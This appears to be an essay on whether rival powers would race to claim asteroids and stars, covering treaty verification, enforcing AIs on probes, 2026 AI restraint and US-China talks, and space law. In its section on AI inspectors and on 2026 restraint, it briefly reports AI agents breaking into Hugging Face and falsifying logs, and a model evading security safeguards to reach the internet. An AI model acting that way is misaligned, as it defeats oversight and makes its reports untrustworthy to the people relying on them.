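A pact to leave the asteroids alone would be easier to keep if each side could quickly see whether the other was obeying it. With the numbers above, a government would have to discover a violation and respond within about 1.2 doublings of the violator's strength. That allows fifteen months if the violator's strength doubles every year, but only five weeks if it doubles every month.

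Missile-warning satellites can detect the hot exhaust of rockets launched from Earth, so launches are hard to hide, but their cargo is easier to conceal. Seven Starship flights could lift a 1,000-tonne factory, and they might not stand out among hundreds of ordinary flights. A treaty could let inspectors examine every cargo, but this would work only if they knew about every launch site.

Mining is harder to police, since inspectors can't easily tell what the metal is for. A treaty would do better to limit something they can measure, such as the total area of solar collectors. But inspectors relying on telescopes would have trouble enforcing such a limit in the asteroid belt.

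Inspectors would need a spacecraft nearby to look more closely. A probe can take two years to reach an asteroid, and in that time industry that doubles every month would grow about 17-million-fold. So the inspectors' instruments would have to travel with the first mining machines. Data from the instruments could reach Earth from anywhere in the asteroid belt in under an hour.

A fast launch to another star might be visible from far away. Delivering the energy for one 15-tonne fusion probe in a single day would take about an eighth as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the waste heat would be hard to miss. A five-kilogram rocket leaving an asteroid at a tenth of light speed would be much easier to hide. No treaty has ever had to verify anything like this, so these are guesses based on physics alone.

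### Out of reach of punishment

Nobody can bring back a fast interstellar probe, because it carries only enough fuel to brake at its destination. Its owner could still order it to shut down, since radio signals travel faster than any probe. If a probe left for Alpha Centauri at 80% of light speed and its owner sent the order a year later, the signal would catch up after another four years, shortly before the probe arrived. At 99% of light speed, the same order would take 99 years to catch up, long after the probe had reached any nearby star. The probe would also respond to the order only if its builder had designed it to, and rivals couldn't check that after launch.

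Punishing a colony around another star would be just as hard. If a colony at Alpha Centauri broke an agreement, the news would take 4.3 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at 80% of light speed would take another 5.4 years to get there. In those 9.7 years, industry that doubles every year would grow more than 800-fold.

It could take millions of years just for news of aggression to reach another galaxy, as Forethought points out. Each of the aggressor's neighbours would also prefer to strengthen its own defences and let others punish the aggressor. Trade would suffer too, because a partner in the Andromeda galaxy could cheat for about two million years before anyone on Earth found out.

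Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly as long as a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. By that standard, a government on Earth could rule the whole solar system, where signals take hours. But a message to Alpha Centauri takes 17 times as long as that voyage did.

### Whether AI could make promises hold

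AI could make deals easier to check by analyzing satellite images, cargo records and factory output far more cheaply than human inspectors. A country that wanted to cheat could also use AI to forge records. Cheaper monitoring would therefore help most where inspectors have their own instruments and don't depend on data from the other side.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that AI might produce reliable lie detectors, which leaders could use to show they mean to keep a treaty. These would help when governments hide their strength, since one government could ask another's officials whether they had a secret launch site. They would help much less with shifts in power, because a leader who sincerely intends to keep a treaty today may have good reasons to break it when the country is four times as strong, or may have lost an election by then.

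The post's other suggestion is to build a superintelligent AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. If that refusal were permanent, it would solve the problem in the example, because the rival would be unable to break its promise however strong it grew. But other countries would have to be sure that the owner couldn't retrain the system or keep a second one without the restriction.

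Rivals that relied on an AI system to inspect treaty compliance would also have to trust it to behave as designed. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An AI inspector that falsified its records could be worse than none, because governments would rely on its reports.

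AI systems might also make deals with each other by reading each other's code. Suppose two governments each let a program decide whether to race for the asteroid belt, and each program can read the other first. Both programs follow the rule "wait if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise race". The belt is worth 1 if either side races and 1.2 if both wait, and a side racing alone would get two-thirds of it. If both wait, each gets 0.6. Racing alone would bring a government 0.67, but if it changes its program to race, the other program will race too, and the government that made the change will get 0.5 at best. Both governments therefore keep the rule. If the programs couldn't read each other, both sides would race.

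This solution works for short programs, but it's doubtful for present AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. A government could also show its rival one system and then use another. Revealing the real one might expose its weaknesses, much as Japan would have helped Russia by explaining its war plans. The method would be more promising if both sides could build a fairly simple system together and watch it run on hardware that neither controls alone.

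### An enforcing AI on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, by Delaney and Taylor, which Forethought published in August 2026, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system be required to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules wherever the probe settles. The proposal is meant for places that no government could reach in time. Its name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property but does little else. Delaney and Taylor note that a supplement on space governance from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mentions the idea in passing. They add that it didn't originate there, since Avi Parrack and others have also thought along these lines.

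The nightwatchman would be more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would watch the growth of local industry and stop anyone from building an AI that could overpower it. A probe could leave the colony only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. The nightwatchman would also protect property, prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and stop experiments that might destroy the universe, if physics allows that. It could enforce contracts between distant stars and perhaps collect taxes.

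Very slow probes and probes that couldn't copy themselves could travel without a nightwatchman. But the system would have to be ready before anyone launched a probe that could win a race, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up.

Delaney and Taylor name several drawbacks. Bad rules could last for a very long time, and rules that are hard to change could block moral progress. Making the rules easy to change could let somebody rewrite them for bad ends. Lawful authorities could send updates, but the expansion of the universe would eventually carry some colonies out of reach.

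The nightwatchmen could also fail. If they were all identical, a single flaw could affect every colony at once. Using different designs would avoid that, but each new design might have its own flaw. Among ten billion colonies, even a failure rate of one in a billion would leave about ten without a working nightwatchman.

Finally, the nightwatchmen would have to watch people closely, and might need to monitor every large factory. Delaney and Taylor accept that this would reduce some people's freedom and privacy. They suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once every reachable star has been settled and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, though this would leave nothing to prevent suffering. They say they would probably oppose their own plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules.

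The proposal is a good answer to the problem of punishing violations far away, but it depends on a deal before the first launch. Rivals would have to agree on the rules, trust that whoever built the nightwatchmen hadn't made them secretly loyal to someone, and have a way to stop anyone who launched without one. If they could do this, a similar system might work on Earth. A country that expected to become four times as strong as its rival could make its promise of a fair share believable by putting an enforcing AI in its factories while the two were still equally strong.

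### Restraint between AI rivals in 2026

AI companies and governments took some steps towards restraint in 2026. None concerned space, but they show what rivals have been willing to give up so far.

Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause had caused it to lose ground to competitors (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

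Anthropic went further on 30 November, this time without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would start the main training of its next model in January instead of November. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects will continue, making up for some of the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

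These steps are better evidence of restraint than the September statements, because the companies give something up by taking them. But the delay is short, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Amodei thinks only a law could make every company comply. He wants Congress to require independent testing and a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before companies use much stronger models to improve their successors. A government can enforce such rules on companies in its own country, but nobody can enforce them on the United States and China.

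Even among companies, a limit is hard to measure. OpenAI proposed a flexible cap on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and suggested measuring a model's progress by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text. UA.News's Chinese version of the article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this measure differently, so their results are hard to compare. It also notes that an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

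The United States and China deeply distrusted each other when they met for talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese leaders tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

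In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold further talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would still have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to tell each other about.

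In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had begun a new AI dialogue and were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A rival would find it very hard to tell from outside whether a person had approved an attack. Both countries may keep the promise anyway, because neither wants a machine to start a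 war by mistake.

The two governments have shown much less restraint in competing for power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said America "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

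The incident channel could help prevent a race that starts by mistake, since a government could ask about a suspicious event before reacting. It wouldn't help with the harder problem in Fearon's and Powell's work, because neither country has offered to limit how strong it becomes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

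## How the number of leading powers changes the outcome

The number of leading powers affects whether there is a race for space but does not settle it. A power with no serious rival could leave the asteroids alone for as long as it liked, without needing anyone else to promise the same, though it can have its own reasons to hurry. A multipolar transition could set off a race, but two rivals that can watch each other closely might both prefer to wait.

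### Five ways it could go

In the table below, "time for reflection" means the time people have to work out what they want space for before anyone makes choices that are hard to undo.

| Case | Speed of expansion | Spending on rivalry | Time for reflection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One power before expansion begins | Whatever it chooses | Low, apart from the cost of staying in control | As long as it stays in control | Whoever controls that power |
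| One power that emerges through expansion | Fast until it dominates | Possibly high at first, then low | Little before it wins, plenty afterwards | Whoever grew fastest |
| Two equal powers | Fast, unless each trusts or can watch the other | Anything from almost nothing to half the prize | As long as both hold back | Each side, for its own share |
| Many powers | Close to that of the fastest | Possibly more than with two | As long as the least patient holds back | Each for its own share, with the fastest getting most |
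| Several powers under a binding agreement | Whatever they agree | The cost of inspection and enforcement | As long as the agreement holds | The parties, and perhaps nobody else |

A power that dominates Earth before anyone expands into space would lose very little by waiting, but others could catch up if it alone stopped growing. If it were 99 times as strong as everyone else combined and stopped growing while the others doubled their strength every year, they would catch up in 6.6 years. To get fifty years for reflection, it would have to hold everyone else back too, and many people would call that tyranny even if its purpose was to decide wisely.

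If a single leading power emerges only through expansion into space, the early years look like any other race. The winner no longer has to hurry afterwards, but it may already have sent out probes that it can't recall. It is also likely to be the power that accepted the fewest limits during the race.

Whether two powers with equally good AI have reason to race depends on how fast machinery multiplies, how quickly each side can respond to a launch, and what each side wants. If machinery doubles every year and each side can respond within a month, neither has much reason to race. But if machinery doubles every month and a response takes a year, a side that waits while the other races loses almost everything. Two governments that each want a thousandth of the Sun's output, and don't fear each other, have no reason to race, but if each wants to outrank the other, they can't both be satisfied,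 however much energy there is.

The size of the lead also changes how much rivals waste. In the contest where rivals burn part of one galaxy to win a second, two equal rivals burn half a galaxy in total. If one side instead starts with 96% of the first galaxy and the other with 4%, the weaker side burns everything it has, the stronger side does best to burn 16% of a galaxy, and together they burn only a fifth. The weaker side still wins a fifth of the second galaxy, five times what it started with.

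### When there are many powers

Adding more equal powers worsens some problems and eases one. The table uses the same contest and assumes each power has a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others.

| Number of equal powers | Share of a galaxy they burn in the contest | Chance that all of them hold back | Strength of the others combined, relative to one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
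| 2 | 50% | 90% | Equal |
| 5 | 80% | 77% | 4 times |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 9 times |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 19 times |

If there are twenty equal powers, at least one will probably break an agreement not to claim space. But the other nineteen could then act against it. If its strength doubled every year while theirs stayed the same, it would need more than four years to match their combined strength. With only two equal powers, one growing at that rate would pull ahead of its rival at once. So a world of many powers could be safer than a world of two, provided the others notice the violation and don't each leave the punishment to somebody else.

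In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. He argues that a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop such competition.

A defensive advantage does much less to calm a race for unclaimed territory, because it protects what an actor already holds, and nobody holds the asteroids yet. If whoever reached an asteroid could defend it forever, getting there early would be worth even more. In Hanson's account of the interstellar frontier, colonists can defend a settled star with few resources, yet they still race as hard as they can for the unsettled ones. Strong defences would calm a race for space only after the powers had agreed on who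 owns what, or after somebody had claimed everything worth having.

### An agreement that expires

A binding agreement would let several powers wait together, but they would have to decide how long it should last. Forethought argues for explicitly temporary commitments where nobody yet has the wisdom to choose well, and gives the use of space resources as an example. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living generation. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

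Unlike a temporary satellite agreement, a temporary ban on claiming asteroids encourages powers to prepare for its end. If everyone knows that the ban ends in twenty years, each power has a reason to spend the nineteenth year building rockets and seed factories, and the race starts the day the ban expires. A power that expects to be ahead by then also has a reason to block any renewal. It would be safer to let the powers renegotiate after twenty years but keep the ban in force until they agree on new rules. However, the power that most favors the ban could then block any change, so some powers might refuse to sign.

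### Launching before anyone knows what space is for

The most pessimistic view of a multipolar transition concerns the goals that probes would carry. Engineers can test designs for a probe that travels almost as fast as light, and they can stop when physics allows no further improvement, but there is no comparable test for ideas about what people should do with billions of galaxies. People would have to decide, for instance, whether digital minds can suffer, and whether a galaxy full of happy people is better than one left alone. The probes may well be ready long before these questions are answered.

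A power without rivals could keep its finished probes at home until it had a better idea of what goals to give them. A power in a race would lose galaxies by waiting, so it would launch as soon as the probes were ready, with whatever goals its leaders had at the time. It would probably also have put most of its computing power into winning, leaving little for AI systems that could help its leaders think about those goals. This could lead to *value lock-in*, in which the goals that govern how resources are used become fixed for the long term. The leaders themselves might have rejected those goals after more thought.

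Rushing to launch probes early may not secure a claim to space, because faster probes that leave later can overtake the early ones, at least until probes travel at close to the speed of light.

A side that launches late would still get a share of the galaxies. Whether a smaller share is worth accepting depends on how bad the rushed goals are. Suppose a delay would leave a side with a third of the galaxies instead of half. Waiting is better if each galaxy would yield less than two-thirds as much value under rushed goals as under carefully chosen ones. If the delay would leave the side with only one galaxy in 4,097, waiting is better only if each galaxy would yield less than a two-thousandth as much under rushed goals. Somebody who thinks that nearly all the possible value lies in one very specific use of matter might wait even then, while somebody who thinks most decent futures are about equally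 good would launch without waiting.

The AI systems running the race might also agree not to race, but each side would have to verify how the other's system reasons, and nobody can do that with current systems.

I find none of these replies fully reassuring on its own.

 

A racer could also launch probes before deciding their final purpose. Each probe could claim a star, defend it, use as little of it as possible and wait for instructions from home. If a probe left at 99% of light speed for a galaxy a billion light years away, people at home could think for about ten million years and their radioed instructions would still arrive before the probe did. This resembles the plan of Shulman's Eudaimonians, who postpone creating happy lives until there is nothing left to claim.

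A power that launched probes with open-ended instructions would still have to decide before launch whose messages they should obey. If the probes obeyed a head of state, anyone who later seized that office would gain control of the galaxies. So open-ended instructions make a race less likely to lock in the wrong use of space, but the race could still lock in who gets to choose. Such instructions also help less in the solar system, where a power trying to outgrow its rival has to use the asteroids immediately.

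Having time also does not guarantee that anyone will reflect. A ruler without rivals could consult AI advisers for a century, or could ask them only how to carry out a plan he already has. The advisers might also be far better than people at engineering but no better at moral philosophy, where answers are much harder to check.

### Who decides if one power wins

A single winner would end the race, but a lead of a year or two could turn into permanent control. Forethought fears that a country or company could gain such control by taking unowned resources in the solar system, and Stone fears the same of whoever first controls the Sun's energy. The winner needn't have set out to rule anyone. An asteroid-mining company that built its mines for profit could have a five-year head start when self-replicating machinery arrived. If the machinery doubled every year, the company would have 32 times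 as much as a new competitor.

Forethought also expects that a project that builds superintelligence could become something like a world government without anyone planning it. The project would have to decide whose orders the system follows, and the obvious choice is its own governing board, which would also settle any case the written rules left unclear. Even a democracy could become autocratic after such a victory, because its government would no longer need its citizens as workers or soldiers. Its AI systems might also be loyal to the leader personally, or have a hidden loyalty that somebody built into them.

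How much the number of leading powers matters depends on how a single leader would be organized. Forethought thinks the most promising plans with a single leader are a country with several AI companies and strong protections against a takeover, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a project that includes the whole world. It suggests that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier and that several branches of government oversee it. Under such arrangements, many people within a single power could still block a decision. They could also disagree for so long that no decision was made, which might be an advantage when the question is whether to claim space.

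A large lead also gives the leader room to slow down. Forethought imagines that China might even agree to let the United States go through an intelligence explosion alone, if the United States promised to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. Inspectors could check China's compliance by tracking chips and researchers. But the deal would face Fearon's commitment problem, because China would have to rely on the American promise after the United States had become far stronger.

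### Coordination before the frontier moves away

According to Hanson, the crucial time for setting common rules begins when interstellar travel first becomes possible. Even if there is only one power at that moment, the expansion could still turn into a race among many powers if its colonists' goals drift apart over many generations. Hanson expects that one or two groups determined to win at any cost could be enough to cause such a race, given enough generations of competition.

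After the frontier has passed, the few colonists who stay behind would decide how people live in the region. They would have little competitive reason to stay, so their goals would be somewhat arbitrary. The region's long-run character could depend on details of how those first colonists happened to make their choices. In that case nobody, including the winners of the race, would have locked in their considered values.

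Hanson's conclusion is weaker if probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, because colonists' goals would then have only a few generations to drift. A single power that launched such probes with reliable goals might keep control of its expansion for much longer.

### Why a single power might still hurry

A government's most immediate reason to claim space early is that one of its own factions, such as a province, a company or a group of officials, could launch first and hope that nobody catches up. While probes are still getting faster, the government can respond by sending a faster one. If a faction sends a probe to Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light, a government that can reach 80% has just over three years to launch and still arrive first. If the faction can reach 99% and the government 99.9%, the window shrinks to two weeks. A government that doubts its control over its own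 launch sites might therefore send official probes early.

A single leading power could also stop everyone from settling space. Roman emperors had reason to fear successful generals, because an army that could conquer a province could also march on Rome. A ruler might fear a distant colony for the same reason. In the fifteenth century, Ming China sent large fleets as far as East Africa and then ended the voyages, and no rival at sea made it regret the decision at the time. A power that faced no rivals and valued its own security above all else might leave most of space unused indefinitely. People who think the stars should hold enormous numbers of happy lives would consider that a disaster, though the choice to settle space later would remain open.

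A government might also hurry to claim the asteroids if it fears future rivals on Earth and isn't sure it can hold them back for long. Its leaders may be impatient too, because they have less time than the state does, as with a president who has two years left in office or a dictator in his eighties.

Fear of aliens would justify much less hurry. Suppose alien civilisations surround Earth, and their probes would meet Earth's about a billion light years away. If everyone travels at close to the speed of light, each year of delay moves the meeting place half a light year nearer to Earth. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, that delay loses about one part in 670 million of the volume Earth's probes could have reached. This is seven or eight times the yearly loss from cosmic expansion, but waiting a century would still lose less than a millionth of the volume. The loss would be larger if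 aliens were much closer, though nobody has seen any sign of them.

### The balance of power in late 2026

AI companies appear to be close competitors. OpenAI said it lost ground because of its September pause, which suggests that it didn't have a comfortable lead. But the American companies don't count as separate powers here, because the US government can regulate them all and could take them over. Forethought estimates that pooling the companies' computing power would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. A crisis could therefore turn several competitors into one much stronger actor quite quickly.

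The size of the American lead over other countries depends on what one measures. The table shows the head start each lead would give if the resource doubled every year, based on Parrack's comparison of AI models and computing power and Forethought's estimate for rockets.

| American advantage | Lead ratio | Equivalent head start |
|---|---|---|
| Models, compared with China, if the lead is three months | 1.2 | 3 months |
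| AI computing power, compared with China | 9 | 3.2 years |
| Launch capacity, compared with the rest of the world, once Starship is flying | 99 | 6.6 years |

These head starts can't be added together, and each would matter only if its resource limited growth. If everyone had good enough AI and plenty of robots, but few could reach orbit, the head start in the last row would matter most. A world that looked multipolar when comparing AI models could then have only one country able to start a land grab.

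Manufacturing could instead favor China, which has a larger manufacturing sector than the United States and makes most of the world's solar panels. If an industrial explosion depends on how quickly a country can build robots and power plants, China could start behind in AI and still grow faster. It would also have a strong reason to build its own reusable rockets once it had something worth launching. An American lead of 99 to 1 in launch capacity could then shrink within a few years, especially if Chinese engineers could copy a design that already worked.

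Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan also have some influence, since each supplies essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because new chip plants and their equipment take a long time to build. They could strengthen their position by building more advanced plants at home.

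Their influence could extend to space as long as factories on asteroids need chips from Earth. A supplier that disapproved of a land grab could refuse to sell the electronics for it. But that power would last only until the buyer could make its own chips, so these countries would need to ask well before then for a say in how space is divided.

The evidence therefore fits two unequal powers better than two equal ones, with a few other countries holding leverage that may not last. The United States is ahead in computing and launch, and China may be ahead in mass production. If those strengths roughly offset each other, both countries could reach the asteroids at about the same time. If launch capacity is the bottleneck, a single power is more likely to emerge through expansion. The others would then have to stop it or strike a deal before its factories had doubled many times.

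## What space law now lets an actor take

The first company or country to send self-replicating machinery to the asteroids would face few legal limits. The main ones are in the 17 articles of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002), whose parties include the United States, Russia and China.

### What the treaty allows and forbids

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every state freely explore and use outer space, with access to all areas of the Moon and other celestial bodies. States must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but no article specifies what a country that mines an asteroid would owe the others.

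Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state can make any part of space its own, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The American flags on the Moon therefore give the United States no land there.

The Outer Space Treaty's limits also apply to private companies. Under Article VI, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise their activities.

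Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A state that has reason to think its plans could cause harmful interference must consult the others before it goes ahead. A state that fears such interference from another's plans can ask for talks, but neither rule lets it veto those plans.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted these terms while they were racing to land people on the Moon. Both had already backed a ban on national claims in a 1963 UN declaration, which the General Assembly adopted unanimously. They most likely agreed because neither knew who would get there first. Each gave up the right to a claim it might never have been able to make, and no longer had to fear that its rival would claim the Moon. They also gave up little of practical value, since nobody could do anything useful with lunar land.

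Both sides got other things they wanted, including the freedom to keep flying spy satellites over each other. According to the Wikipedia article *Outer Space Treaty*, the treaty grew out of arms control proposals that the UN General Assembly debated in December 1966, and it bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty is good evidence that close rivals can give up something valuable that neither can use yet, especially as part of a larger deal, but much weaker evidence that they would do so once machines could use it to gain power within a few years.

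### Whether mining counts as appropriation

The treaty never mentions mining. In April 2026, delegates argued about this gap at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The American delegation said that Article II doesn't stop a state or a licensed company from owning material it has removed from the Moon or an asteroid, and that Article I permits the removal as free use. Lawyers often compare this to fishing on the high seas, where fishers own their catch even though nobody owns the ocean.

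Russia's delegation argued that resources are an integral part of outer space, so every rule that applies to space applies to them too. It objected to national laws that legalise the appropriation of what companies extract. On this reading, a government can't give a company a right that the government itself doesn't have. India, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, was more cautious. It expressed concern about national mining laws and asked the subcommittee to work out how those laws fit with the treaty.

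State practice supports the American reading for small amounts. The United States, the Soviet Union and China have all brought back Moon rock and treated it as their own. But the comparison with fishing weakens as the amounts grow. Fish can breed, and fishing leaves the ocean in place, whereas a company that refined an entire asteroid would use up the celestial body itself, which no state may appropriate.

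Several countries have written the American reading of space law into their own laws. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, while disclaiming any national claim to the asteroids themselves. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 and Japan in 2021, and the United Arab Emirates has one too. Saudi Arabia has drafted its own rules. These laws give a company rights that its own country's courts will protect, but they don't oblige other governments to recognise those rights, and they don't stop a Chinese company from landing on the same asteroid.

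### Rival rules for the Moon

The United States has also gathered support through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for space exploration. Eight countries signed in 2020, and Mauritius became the 70th in July 2026, according to The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon*. The article defends the Accords as a way to settle unclear points of law without the consent of China and Russia, which it says would never agree to rules that respect freedom and innovation.

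The Accords endorse resource extraction and introduce *safety zones*, areas around a work site in which other operators should coordinate with whoever is working there. The zones are meant to be temporary and to respect free access. Russia sees them as a special legal regime for parts of celestial bodies. Even Italy, which has signed the Accords, wants more detail on how the zones would work without restricting access.

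China and Russia haven't signed the Artemis Accords and are building their own programme, the International Lunar Research Station. Both camps are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, so each must consult the other about harmful interference and can ask to visit the other's bases. But a Chinese crew that came to an American safety zone would only have to show due regard for the work inside, with no duty to stop at the zone's edge.

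The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have settled more of this. It covers the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system, and calls them and their resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its members can't own resources "in place", though those words leave some room to argue that they can own what they have removed. They promise to set up an international regime for mining once mining is about to become feasible. The regime must share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration.

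The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the Moon Agreement. The duty to share is probably the main reason, because a country that expects to mine first has the most to lose by promising a share before it knows the terms. American supporters of space settlement campaigned against the agreement, arguing that it would scare off investors. The American position has changed little since. In April 2026, the American delegation referred to four core space treaties, leaving out the Moon Agreement, and called it counterproductive to discuss sharing resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale.

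### The talks at the United Nations

The UN's space committee set up a working group in 2021 to draft principles for the use of space resources. The work plan published by UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* allows until 2027 to finish them. The General Assembly could then adopt the principles in a resolution, but only as recommendations. Britain, Australia and Canada want the text to state that it creates no binding rights or obligations.

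*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, separates the clauses that have broad support from those that don't. Members broadly accept that mining must not amount to national appropriation. They disagree on whether to state that extraction "does not inherently constitute" appropriation, the clause that matters most to a mining company. They also dispute safety zones and a clause asking states to avoid destroying a celestial body. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (Space Renaissance International, 2025) shows that the extraction clause was still unsettled in a later draft, from October 2025.

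States have not agreed on what counts as a space resource. The draft principles cover minerals, water and gases, and wording still under negotiation would exclude satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy. Russia wants a broader definition that includes orbits and energy. If the exclusion stays, the principles will cover the metal in an asteroid but not orbits near the Sun, which could be worth far more.

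In April 2026 the chair told the United Nations subcommittee that a consolidated draft would be ready by early September, with a meeting on 24 September and up to five more before the next session. The parent committee decides everything by consensus, so any of its 110 members can block a decision. Peter Martinez reports in *COPUOS at a turning point* (2026) that the committee's June session ended without an agreed report, and therefore without an agreed agenda for 2027. Italy, which chairs the committee, was to seek a deal on the agenda at the General Assembly in October. A shortage of money had cut the June session by a day.

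### One company, one asteroid and the best orbits

Suppose an American company sends a 1,000-tonne factory to an asteroid, makes solar collectors from the rock and fills the best orbits near the Sun with them.

The launch is legal if the American government authorises it. Other states can ask for consultations, but they can't forbid the launch. The company could also seek a licence from a country with lighter rules, although any treaty member that licensed it would become responsible for what it did.

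The landing is also legal, but it gives the company no rights over the asteroid. Its rivals are free to land next to its factory. If the company announces a safety zone that covers the whole asteroid, other states could object that this amounts to occupation. Their strongest argument would be the guarantee of free access to all areas. Under Article XII, their representatives could also visit the factory after giving reasonable notice, as long as they offer the same access to their own sites.

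American law gives a company ownership of the metal it extracts from an asteroid. Russia would dispute this, and many developing countries might too. They would have trouble getting a ruling, because the Outer Space Treaty sets up no court and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. If the company uses up the entire asteroid, even governments that accept mining might object.

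Then the factory starts to copy itself. Under Article VIII, building an object on a celestial body doesn't change who owns it, so the company would own the copies if it owned the metal. But the treaty's rules on registration and liability cover launched objects, and it is unclear how they would apply to a collector made from asteroid rock. The American government would still be responsible for the company's activities, so after twenty doublings it would have to supervise about a million factories under a single launch licence.

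The law is weakest on the last step, filling the orbits. Article II applies to all of outer space, so the company can't own an orbit, but no rule limits how many collectors it may put there. A rival could argue that filling an orbit permanently is appropriation "by means of use or occupation". The company would answer that satellites have always occupied orbits and that the rival may use any remaining gaps. Both arguments are plausible, and the collectors would keep operating during the dispute.

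States whose collectors were shaded by the swarm could complain of harmful interference. So could every country on Earth if the swarm dimmed the Sun. The treaty's clause on Earth's environment wouldn't help them much, because it concerns harm from bringing extraterrestrial matter to Earth. They would have to rely on the duty of due regard and on general international law.

Inspectors would also have no right to enter a free-flying collector, because Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty covers only installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty's ban on military bases and weapons tests also applies only on celestial bodies. In open space the treaty forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so the company's government could guard the swarm with conventional missiles.

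Rivals with no legal remedy might use force. According to The Space Review, journalists published documents in July 2026 from a secret 2023 meeting of Chinese and Russian defence researchers. One Chinese presentation called SpaceX's Starlink satellites a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons to destroy them faster than SpaceX could launch replacements. Starlink is legal and tiny compared with what a swarm around the Sun would be.

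### Rules that wait for a trigger

A complete ban on using space resources would stop useful work that threatens nobody, such as making fuel from lunar ice. Forethought therefore suggests "if... then" rules, which would apply only after an event such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of Earth's. The rules could ban large claims or require many countries to approve them first. They could cover the number of objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or only what is beyond the solar system.

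Such a rule works only if everyone can tell when its triggering event has happened. An intelligence explosion would be a poor trigger on its own, because it could begin inside a company that keeps its best models secret, and whoever was ahead would have a reason to deny it.

The size of the space economy is easier to measure but may be the wrong thing to measure. At $686 billion in 2025, it was already more than halfway to 1%, and it could get there through satellite internet and navigation, without any mining. But a factory on an asteroid that used all its output to build more factories would sell nothing and might hardly appear in the statistics.

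A limit on the mass of machinery made off Earth would track the danger more closely. If the limit were a million tonnes, a 1,000-tonne factory would reach it after ten doublings, having used almost none of the asteroid belt. But the rule would have to take effect automatically. If governments started negotiating only once the limit was reached, machinery that doubled every month would far exceed it before they finished.

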